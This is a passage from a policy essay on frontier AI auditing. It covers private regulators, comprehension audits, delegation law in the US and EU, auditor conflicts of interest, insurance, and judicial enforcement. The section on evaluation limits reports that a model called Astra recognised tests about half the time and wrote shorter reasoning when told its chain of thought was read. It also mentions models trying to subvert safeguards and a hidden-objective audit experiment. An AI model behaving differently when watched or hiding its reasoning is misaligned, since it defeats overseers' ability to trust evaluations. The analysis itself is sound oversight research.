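2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome.
3. Each company must buy the services of one licensed regulator and may switch to another.
4. The regulator sets requirements, monitors the company and, where the government allows it, collects fines.
5. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke the regulator's licence.

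The private regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete by demanding less safety, because a regulator that fails to achieve the outcome the government sets can lose its licence.

Hadfield and Clark apply this to the danger that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a deadline for every frontier developer to have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. To get a licence, the company would have to satisfy a group of experts that its work warrants "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts would interpret "high confidence", the most important phrase in the scheme, and refine the test with experience.

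The government must be able to measure outcomes, and the threat of losing a licence must be realistic. There must also be enough private regulators for companies to switch between them. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of the scheme, also assumes that the government is strong enough to make AI companies use a regulator at all.

Frontier AI fits these conditions poorly. Car accidents are common enough to count, but nobody can rank private regulators by the number of AI catastrophes they prevented. Officials would instead have to judge the quality of the regulators' tests, which takes much of the skill they are assumed to lack. There are also few frontier developers. If four regulators shared six clients, each would know that losing one client could ruin it. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every circumstance. The idea looks much better suited to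 frequent, measurable harms such as fraud.

### Comprehension audits

Hadfield has also helped design a gate that applies during development. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) worry that AI now writes so much of the leading developers' code that staff approve work they do not understand. They propose that an auditor examine the people responsible for the work.

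The auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change in how the company trains its models, and studies it before telling anyone. It then gives the people responsible short notice of an oral examination lasting perhaps 90 minutes. They must explain how they designed the work, what it does and how it fails, and they may not use AI to produce their answers. For each important aspect, at least one person must be able to answer. Nobody has to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, which even experts in the field do not understand well.

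The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until its staff show that they understand the work. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. Staff can appeal to a review board, but the pause continues while the board decides.

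The auditor can examine only a sample of the work. If a share *f* of all work would fail an audit, then *n* random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. When 5% would fail, the auditor needs 90 audits for the same chance. Comprehension audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding, but poor at finding a single dangerous change that nobody understood, unless something else leads the auditor to it.

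Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of such a loss in public AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell over the same period, to 36% of the earlier rate for code with signs of AI use and to 46% for other code. Comments are a rough measure of attention, and the leading developers' private code may get more or less attention than these public projects.

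This gate is attractive because experts can already judge whether an engineer understands a design, while nobody can reliably judge whether a frontier model is safe. But a model that staff understand well can still be dangerous. The company's own managers would also have to enforce the pause, so the gate would bind them only if a law or contract required it. No developer has tried comprehension audits, and the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues suggest would omit the mandatory pauses.

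### An auditor that assesses and a public body that blocks

The case for a mandatory audit before release starts from competition. A developer that suspects its model is dangerous loses customers, investors and researchers if it delays release and its competitors don't. As Rodriguez points out, OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. If every developer had to pass the same audit, taking it would not put any of them at a disadvantage.

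An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, tried to solve this problem by agreement. In one version, several developers would use the same auditor, and all would pause if any of their models failed. *Response to Coordinated Pausing* objects that developers will look for an auditor lenient enough to let their own opinions prevail, unless the law requires them all to use a single auditor.

Under a statute, a public body could set the standard, license the auditors and draw on their expertise to decide whether to block the model. Brundage and colleagues favour a similar division, in which private auditors do the assessments and governments set minimum standards and punish negligent audits. They argue that most governments struggle to keep enough experts, and that private auditing prevents any one institution from having too much power over AI. Dario Amodei's proposal of 30 November also leaves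 the power to ban a release with a regulator.

This arrangement still makes officials responsible for a decision they may not fully understand. If they always followed the auditor, the auditor would control the gate in practice. If they often overruled it, developers would lobby them instead of the auditor. A gate at release would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack. To prevent similar accidents, the law would need another gate before risky internal tests.

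According to Wiblin in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Anthropic has circulated a very different draft federal bill. Under the leaked text, the federal government could halt training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a federal court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would consider an auditor's finding as evidence but would have to decide for herself whether the model was too dangerous, without deferring to the regulator. The order would lapse after 45 days.

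None of these proposals gives an auditor a veto with no appeal. The order Florida wants against OpenAI comes closest, because if the outside body refused to approve a model, OpenAI could only go back to the judge. A veto with no appeal would make sense if the auditor almost never made mistakes, or if its mistakes did little harm. Its main advantage is speed, but allowing an appeal would keep that advantage if the model stayed paused until the appeal was over.

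### Private delegation in the United States

American constitutional law limits how much government power a private auditor can hold. Under the *nondelegation doctrine*, Congress may not give away its power to make laws. Inside Global Tech's *Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of the Universal Service Fund* (2025) distinguishes a public version of the doctrine, which covers power given to agencies, from a private one.

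The private nondelegation doctrine goes back to *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the largest coal producers and miners' representatives set working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because some companies could bind competitors whose interests conflicted with theirs. Congress then passed a law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers worked under the commission's authority.

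The closest modern parallel to an AI auditor is the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that Congress recognised in 2020. It writes and enforces national rules on doping and racetrack safety, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees it. In 2022, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the arrangement unconstitutional because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress then gave the FTC that power.

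The argument moved to enforcement. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that the authority still had too much power, because it could investigate and penalise people before the FTC became involved. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits disagreed because the FTC could review the penalties afterwards and write rules to control how the authority enforced the law.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a fund for telephone and internet access that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs with help from a private company. The company estimates the fund's costs, and the FCC uses the estimates to decide what telecommunications firms must pay. *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge* (Perry, Tripp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Fifth Circuit had struck down this arrangement as a "double-layered delegation", from Congress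 to the FCC and from the FCC to the company. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. It held that the FCC had kept all the decision-making authority and relied on the company only for non-binding advice, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*.

The FCC's rules forbid the company from making policy or interpreting unclear provisions. But they let its figures take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days, so an agency can apparently keep its authority without actively approving every decision.

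Days later, the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth and Eighth Circuits' horseracing rulings and told both courts to reconsider. *Consumers' Research* does not settle that dispute, because the horseracing authority does much more than advise. An AI auditor that advised an agency to block a model would resemble the FCC's company, but one that could keep the model off the market by refusing approval itself would resemble the horseracing authority and be much more open to challenge.

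States also limit the power that legislatures can give to private parties. In *Bayside Timber v. Board of Supervisors* (1971), a California appeal court struck down a forestry law that had let timber owners write the logging rules. The auditor's ownership also matters. A federal appeals court held in *Association of American Railroads v. Department of Transportation* (2016) that Congress may not let a self-interested company regulate its competitors, so an auditor partly owned by Google should not have the power to stop an OpenAI model.

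### The Meroni doctrine in the European Union

European law reaches a similar result on different grounds. The High Authority, the forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap metal. In *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958), the Court of Justice annulled decisions made under the scheme. The court held that an EU institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, and must be able to check their use against objective criteria. The institution may not delegate wide discretion, because that would transfer responsibility for policy, and it may not use delegation to avoid duties such as giving reasons.

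The court was more permissive in *United Kingdom v. Parliament and Council* (2014). It upheld the EU securities regulator's power to ban certain trades in an emergency, because legislation closely limited that power and courts could review its use. But the regulator is a public body, and the court noted that the bodies in *Meroni* were private.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint experts to test a frontier model and then make its own decision. Letting the experts decide whether a systemic risk was acceptable would probably violate *Meroni*. Notified bodies can keep some high-risk systems off the market, but legislators wrote the requirements, national authorities supervise the bodies, and the Act requires an appeal procedure.

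### What a lawful gate would need

A private auditor with the power to stop a model would need a specific standard set by a public body. If the standard were only "safe enough", the auditor would have to decide how much danger the public should accept, which is the kind of choice a private body may not make under *Meroni*. An engineer can determine whether a standard such as "no route from the test environment to the internet" is met, and an official can check the finding.

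An agency must also be able to overrule the auditor. In the United States, the safest design would make a refusal binding only once the agency adopts it. An agency with few engineers could use the FCC's method instead, letting the auditor's finding take effect after a short period unless officials object. That would be faster, though a court might doubt that the agency was in control if officials never read the findings.

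The developer needs to be able to appeal to the agency and then to a court. But a developer will never appeal an approval, so these appeals can correct only an auditor that is too strict. To catch an auditor that is too lenient, the agency would have to review a sample of approvals itself.

### What current evaluations can and cannot establish

Even if the law allows an auditor to stop a model, the auditor's decision is only as reliable as the test it is based on. Evaluations are best at showing that a model can do something dangerous. A model that breaks into a secure system during a test has that ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out.

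Test results also transfer poorly to the real world. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a system with tools, and then to several systems working together. Many agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, so testing one of them might have revealed little about what the group would do.

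Rare failures are hard to rule out even under ideal conditions. If a model behaves well in *n* independent tests, an auditor can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less often than about 3 times in *n*. To rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 clean tests. Even a one-in-a-million failure could matter if it were catastrophic, and ruling out that rate takes about three million clean tests.

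This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. According to Rodriguez, researchers found that Astra could tell it was in a test around half the time. If it recognised 1,500 of the 3,000 tests, its good behaviour in those would reveal little about what it does when it believes nobody is watching. The other 1,500 could rule out only a failure rate above one in 500, and they may not be typical of real use.

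Auditors also read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down as it works. When researchers told Astra that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote a much shorter one. These findings make Astra's good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of safety, though they do not show that it would misbehave in secret.

Apollo's assessment of OpenAI's models should depend less on such tests. Its team will also look at whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether models tried to do so during internal use, and whether OpenAI would have noticed the reasoning behind an attempt. Records of internal use are valuable because the models were doing real work, but a record with no attempts is reassuring only if the monitoring would have caught one.

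Astra's testers could not tell whether the model was safe. Astra would go on sale if the law let an auditor stop a model only on evidence of danger, but not if the law required evidence of safety. More testing might not settle the matter, and American and European law both give good reasons for a public body to decide in advance who bears the burden of that doubt. In the meantime, an auditor's power to stop a model would be easier to defend if it depended on precautions the auditor can inspect directly, such as whether a test machine is isolated from the internet.

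## What keeps an auditor honest when its findings carry legal force?

An auditor that finds a test machine connected to the internet when it should be isolated must also be willing to report it. In most audit markets, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor may lose a client by reporting a serious failure and gain others by being known as lenient. Illinois will let developers choose and pay their auditors. AI Frontiers expects the same under Connecticut's pilot and the FRONTIER Act. That bill, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers.

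AI assessors depend on developers for access as well as fees. Brundage and colleagues point out that an assessor needs a developer's cooperation to see that developer's next model. Even a charity that accepts no payment therefore has a reason to soften its conclusions.

Auditors face more pressure to be lenient when their findings can stop a product. A developer loses little by ignoring a harsh advisory report. But if a harsh finding delayed a launch and cost the developer 2% of a week's revenue, the loss at Anthropic's July revenue rate would be $25 million, five times the price of a $5 million audit. The developer would gain much more from a lenient auditor than from a cheap one.

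### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to send the state pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. These audits had legal force because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. In one study of these plants, about 10% had lost a utility connection in the previous year.

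*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a scheme that already had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

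The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
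- In the second year, the fund paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

Near the end, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of readings for particles in chimney gas as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors had apparently invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

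Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement cannot be due entirely to better auditors joining the new system.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest audits changed what plants did when the regulator was likely to act on the findings. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where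 the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. Some auditors kept cheating. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

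The regulator adopted random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since required it nationally for environmental audits. Under those rules, an official's report prevails if it conflicts with the auditor's. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects that this makes private audits advisory, and suggests that an audit should stand unless officials show an error or a conflict of interest.

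### From textile plants to AI developers

Frontier developers have the same reason as Gujarat's plants to prefer a lenient auditor, but re-checking their auditors would be harder. A second laboratory measuring the same chimney should get a similar number, but two honest teams assessing the same AI model may disagree because they tried different attacks or judged the same evidence differently. Re-checks would work best on matters of fact, such as whether a developer ran a promised test or whether a machine had an internet connection.

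Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever employs the monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could ask a few people at a developer to plant a known flaw before an audit. Researchers at Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when they trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed. A planted flaw would test skill as well as honesty, so a regulator could not punish an auditor for dishonesty just because it missed one.

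The small number of developers also weakens the threat of losing a licence. Suppose an auditor has *N* equally valuable clients and is deciding whether to hide a failure at one of them. If it reports the failure, it loses that client. If it hides the failure, it loses nothing unless someone exposes it, in which case it loses its licence and all *N* clients. Honesty is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is greater than 1/*N*. A 20% chance is therefore enough to deter an auditor with ten clients, but an auditor with two would need to face a chance above 50%. This calculation leaves out fines and conscience, but it suggests that regulators should re-check part of every frontier audit instead of sampling one audit in five.

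Random assignment needs several qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. In frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people on safety evaluation. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire all have agreements with OpenAI, so a random draw among them would always give OpenAI an auditor it already works with.

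These organisations also have different skills. Apollo specialises in testing for deception, for example, while SecureBio assesses biological risks. A regulator could draw a lead auditor at random and let it hire specialists. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor has to learn a complicated business, which would make sense for audits of AI developers too.

Auditors in a concentrated market may have more reason to protect their reputations. But without oversight, even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reports reliable. The collapse of Arthur Andersen helps explain this failure.

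### Arthur Andersen and the inspection of auditors

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that hid large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for consulting and other non-audit work. When Andersen partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, they thought the fees could reach $100 million a year.

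Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had strong reason to protect its reputation. But the career of the partner in charge of the Enron audit depended largely on that one client. When Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from the Enron account. The people who sign a large auditor's reports can therefore depend on a client even when the firm does not.

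Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Its clients left and it collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to independent board members, and required audit firms to replace the lead partner on each audit every five years. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted companies to change audit firms as well, but Congress did not require it.

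The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit body under the SEC's supervision. The board registers auditors, sets standards and can fine or ban a firm. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Listed companies pay for it through a compulsory fee, so the auditors it inspects cannot cut off its funding.

Two studies suggest that the inspections improved audits. In 2016, the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board could inspect with those whose auditors it could not, because their governments had refused. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. In 2020, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices reacted more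 strongly to companies' earnings reports after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Both studies use indirect measures of audit quality, because nobody knows the true state of every company's accounts.

Inspectors still find many poor audits. In 2024 they judged that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion in 39% of the audits they reviewed, and in 20% of those by the four largest firms. Inspectors often choose risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

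Auditors can also try to cheat the inspectors. KPMG, another of the largest firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect and improved its files for some of them. Some of the information came from a board employee who hoped for a job at KPMG. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over staff cheating on training exams.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. Staffing it would be the main difficulty, because the inspectors would have to come from the same few hundred specialists as the auditors. Many would have worked with the people they inspect or hope to do so later. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and inspectors would need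 them too.

### Boeing's delegated certification staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers appoint some of their own employees to check and approve designs on its behalf. These employees exercise the government's power, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

Boeing used such staff to certify the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down because of one faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes published an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the authorised staff who answered perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

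The committee also found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the staff who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each person who represents it at a large manufacturer. A manager who interferes with that person's work can now face a civil penalty. Congress kept delegation because the FAA still needed the manufacturers' expertise.

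The AI laws do not let developers' own employees certify models for the state, but some proposals come close. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits that would leave a developer's managers to enforce any pause. The Apollo team at OpenAI has more protection because another organisation employs its members. Yet Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If such a team gained the power to block a model, a rule against its members taking jobs at OpenAI soon afterwards would matter more than it does now.

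### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

Andersen knew a great deal and gave way, but TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, apparently did not know that its client was committing fraud. TÜV was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker that needed TÜV's certificate to sell in Europe. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants.

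TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP could hide the industrial silicone. TÜV did not test the implants or examine PIP's business records, which might have shown that it was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it made. TÜV followed the usual procedure, in which an auditor examines the manufacturer's quality system and largely trusts the documents the manufacturer supplies.

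A patient sued TÜV in Germany, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017) held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, but must take all necessary steps if evidence suggests that a product breaks the rules. The court left national law to decide whether patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent and liable to many other women.

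The prospect of paying damages is a weak incentive when courts in two countries disagree and the dispute takes eleven years to resolve. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices does not rely on it, and requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers of higher-risk devices without warning at least once every five years.

An AI auditor could make the same mistake as TÜV. The Illinois access rule covers the materials an auditor needs, but the developer supplies them. An auditor that reads only those materials could confirm that a developer has a good written procedure for isolating its test machines and never learn that engineers ignore it. To find out, the auditor would need to compare the documents with records the developer did not prepare for the audit, such as network logs or computing bills.

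### Insurance instead of auditors

Like Weil, AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, but its main reason is to avoid the auditor's conflict of interest. An auditor that wrongly approves a dangerous developer still keeps its fee, whereas an insurer that makes the same mistake may have to pay for the harm. The insurer therefore has a reason to find out how the developer tests its models, and can charge more or refuse cover if it finds the testing inadequate.

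The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but the insurer would bear some of the cost of being lenient. That cost could come years later, so a manager at the insurer who wants more business this year may still underprice the risk.

An insurer may also invest in safety when its clients would not. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which protects the houses around it. The owner has little reason to pay for the neighbours' safety, but a company that insures the whole street does. A company that insured several AI developers could gain from funding research that made all their models safer.

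Oxford Law Blogs (2025) extends this idea by proposing that frontier developers share liability for one another's catastrophic failures. They might then insure themselves jointly, as many large American law firms do, and monitor one another. Developers would understand the technology much better than an outside insurer. But the developers would own their inspector, and might agree on low standards if none of them expected a catastrophe.

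Insurers may lack the information to do this work. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist, so they cannot price the risk. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' precautions. Some insurers are already trying to leave the market. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

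An insurer that wanted better information would have to hire an auditor, so compulsory insurance would change who employs the auditor more than it would replace auditing. That could be an improvement, since an insurer wants an accurate report and a developer may not. Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals for auditing services" but, because there is so little evidence, do not yet recommend a payment model.

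No insurer could cover the worst losses. Once an insurer has paid up to its policy's limit, it loses nothing more if the harm is greater, just like a developer that would already be bankrupt.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes to raise more money through catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the fund would pay for the harm and the investors would lose their money. But the world's catastrophe bonds were worth a little over $50 billion in 2025, and most covered storms and earthquakes. Even if all that money were used to cover AI risk, it would pay for only about 5% of a $1 trillion loss.

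Compulsory insurance is therefore a poor substitute for auditors where the main worry is a disaster larger than any insurer's capital.

### Comparing the remedies

If the state assigns auditors, developers cannot shop for a lenient one. But an official could assign a hostile auditor to a company that has criticised the government, and Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense shows that this worry is realistic. Choosing at random from a list of qualified auditors would prevent both problems.

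Rotating auditors is a weaker safeguard because the developer can still choose the next one. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors' terms did not prevent widespread false reports. In frontier AI, rotation would also discard knowledge that takes auditors months to acquire.

Paying auditors from a central fund breaks the link between a favourable report and the next payment. The fund would be easy to finance, since a levy of 0.01% of revenue would raise $6.5 million a year from Anthropic alone at its July revenue rate. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, according to the law firm Cooley, so Illinois could collect audit fees similarly. But a fund does little if the developer can still dismiss the auditor.

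Making auditors liable for negligent reports gives victims someone else to sue, but a 20-person auditor could not pay the damages from a major accident. Heavy liability would probably drive small auditors out of the market or make the rest refuse approval whenever they had any doubt. Inspecting auditors has better evidence behind it, from Gujarat and the accounting board, and can catch a careless auditor before anyone is hurt.

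| Remedy | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by the state | No, the developer chooses | No, hiring an auditor is voluntary |
| Rotation | Not required | Not required |
| Central fund | No, the developer pays | No |
| Auditor liability | No special rule | No special rule, though an auditor can lose its designation or registration |
| Inspection of auditors | No, though the state receives a redacted report | The state will oversee auditors, but has no required programme of re-checks |
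| Limits on financial ties | Yes | Yes |

Both states rely mainly on limiting financial ties. The Illinois ban on tying payment to the audit's result stops a developer from promising a bonus for a pass, but not from hiring a different auditor the following year.

The Illinois rule may also allow the kind of consulting work that compromised Andersen. Latham & Watkins describe a ban on the auditor or the developer having a financial interest "in the other party", which could mean only shares or loans. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes a ban on any financial interest between them except payment for the service. Under that broader reading, an auditor could not also sell the developer advice on designing its safeguards. A judge or the attorney general may have to decide which reading is right.

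The White House Accord has no such rule to interpret. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules, but Andersen's consulting income supports her point that nobody should assess controls they helped to design.

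California has more room to improve its rules before they take effect, because its Government Operations Agency does not have to finish the designation system for independent verification organizations until 2028. The agency could consider making surprise re-checks and waiting periods conditions of designation. Illinois would probably need to amend its act to take the choice of auditor away from developers. If developers kept that choice, the state could still pay a second team to re-check the most important factual findings in each audit. There are so few large developers that this would require only a handful of re-checks a year.

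## How does enforcement change the courts and the auditors?

A court can usually close a damages case once the defendant has paid. But if it orders OpenAI to keep its hacking tests off the internet, it will have to return to the case, because someone has to check the tests and the company will eventually want to change the order. This continuing enforcement makes a judge more like a manager. It also changes the role of auditors, because most AI auditors today only give advice, which developers can ignore.

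### The judge as manager

*The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (Chayes, 1976) described this change in courts. In a traditional lawsuit, two sides argue about something that has already happened, the judge sees the evidence they choose to present, the remedy matches the harm, and the case ends. But federal judges dealing with segregated schools, prisons and monopolies were writing detailed orders, called *decrees*, about how institutions must behave in future, and then supervising whether they complied.

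In one of his examples, a patient proves that a mental hospital has denied him treatment. Ordering the superintendent to "cease to deny" it does little good, because someone still has to work out what treatment the hospital must provide. An order telling an AI developer to stop being careless would likewise leave open what the developer must do.

Judges rarely know enough to write a decree alone. Chayes suggests they typically ask the two sides to negotiate a draft, and often want the defendant's help because nobody else knows the institution as well. People are also more likely to obey terms they have agreed to. But an AI developer would then help write its own restrictions, and the judge might have to join the bargaining to protect people outside the case. Chayes warns that joining the bargaining takes up a judge's time and weakens the judge's claim to be disinterested.

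He still thought the new role was workable, and inevitable in a heavily regulated society. He admitted that his evidence was impressionistic, so his article is more useful as a description of what judges were doing than as proof that they did it well.

### One judge and the telephone industry

The fullest test of Chayes's idea is the break-up of AT&T, which owned most of the American telephone system. The government sued in 1974, arguing that AT&T used its local monopolies to hold back competitors in other markets. The two sides settled in January 1982, and Judge Harold Greene approved the settlement that August with changes he had recommended, according to the Congressional Research Service (1984).

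AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional companies in January 1984. The regional companies still had local monopolies, so the decree barred them from long-distance calls, equipment manufacturing and information services, such as selling news or data over the telephone line. They also needed permission to enter any business outside telephones.

Greene soon had to decide much more than whether anyone had broken the law. He let the local telephone companies keep the Yellow Pages. He ruled on a map of about 160 areas within which a local company could carry calls (Greene, 1983, *United States of America v. Western Electric Company, Inc*). In 1984, he received so many requests to enter new businesses that he wrote general conditions for them, which an agency would have called a regulation. One condition capped outside business at 10% of a company's revenue.

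To get a waiver, a regional company had to show that there was no substantial possibility that it could use its monopoly to impede competition in the new market. It applied first to the Justice Department and then to Greene, and competitors could object at both stages. The companies filed well over a hundred requests, and Greene granted most of them. But even a successful request could take years, and a competitor that expected to lose could still gain from the delay. *Costs of delay and rent-seeking under the modification of final judgment* (Rubin and Dezhbakhsh, 1995) examined the cost of these delays and the accompanying "rent-seeking", the effort companies put into winning favourable decisions instead of customers.

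The longest fights were over the main restrictions. Judge Williams recounted in a 1993 appeal that the Justice Department had promised to report every three years on whether they were still necessary. In February 1987 the department recommended lifting most of them. Greene refused to open information services fully, and an appeals court told him in 1990 to reconsider. He lifted that restriction in July 1991 but made clear that he would have kept it if free to decide. The change took effect in October 1991, 56 months after the recommendation. At OpenAI's recent average of 112 days between releases, an AI developer would release about 15 models in that time.

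By then Greene was sometimes stricter than the government that had brought the case. In 1992, according to Judge Silberman's opinion, the seven regional companies and the United States together appealed his refusal to grant a waiver for the signals that set up long-distance calls. In a traditional lawsuit, a judge rarely insists on a restriction that the plaintiff no longer wants.

Even the test for changing the decree was still unsettled twelve years after Greene approved it. In 1994 AT&T needed his permission to buy McCaw, the largest American mobile telephone company, and the parties showed "considerable disagreement" over how the test worked (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1994).

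Congress eventually took the job away from him. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Antitrust Reform Act of 1992* (1992) describes a bill that would have had the regional companies apply to the Attorney General instead. The bill failed, but the Telecommunications Act of 1996 ended the decree and let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decide when each company could offer long-distance calls.

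Greene had the case for 18 years and came to know the industry better than almost any other judge. AT&T's long-distance competitors grew under the decree. But the FCC regulated the same companies throughout, so they had to satisfy two authorities. California has no agency with general power over AI safety, so a judge supervising OpenAI there would be less likely to duplicate an agency's work but would have more to decide.

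### Technical committees

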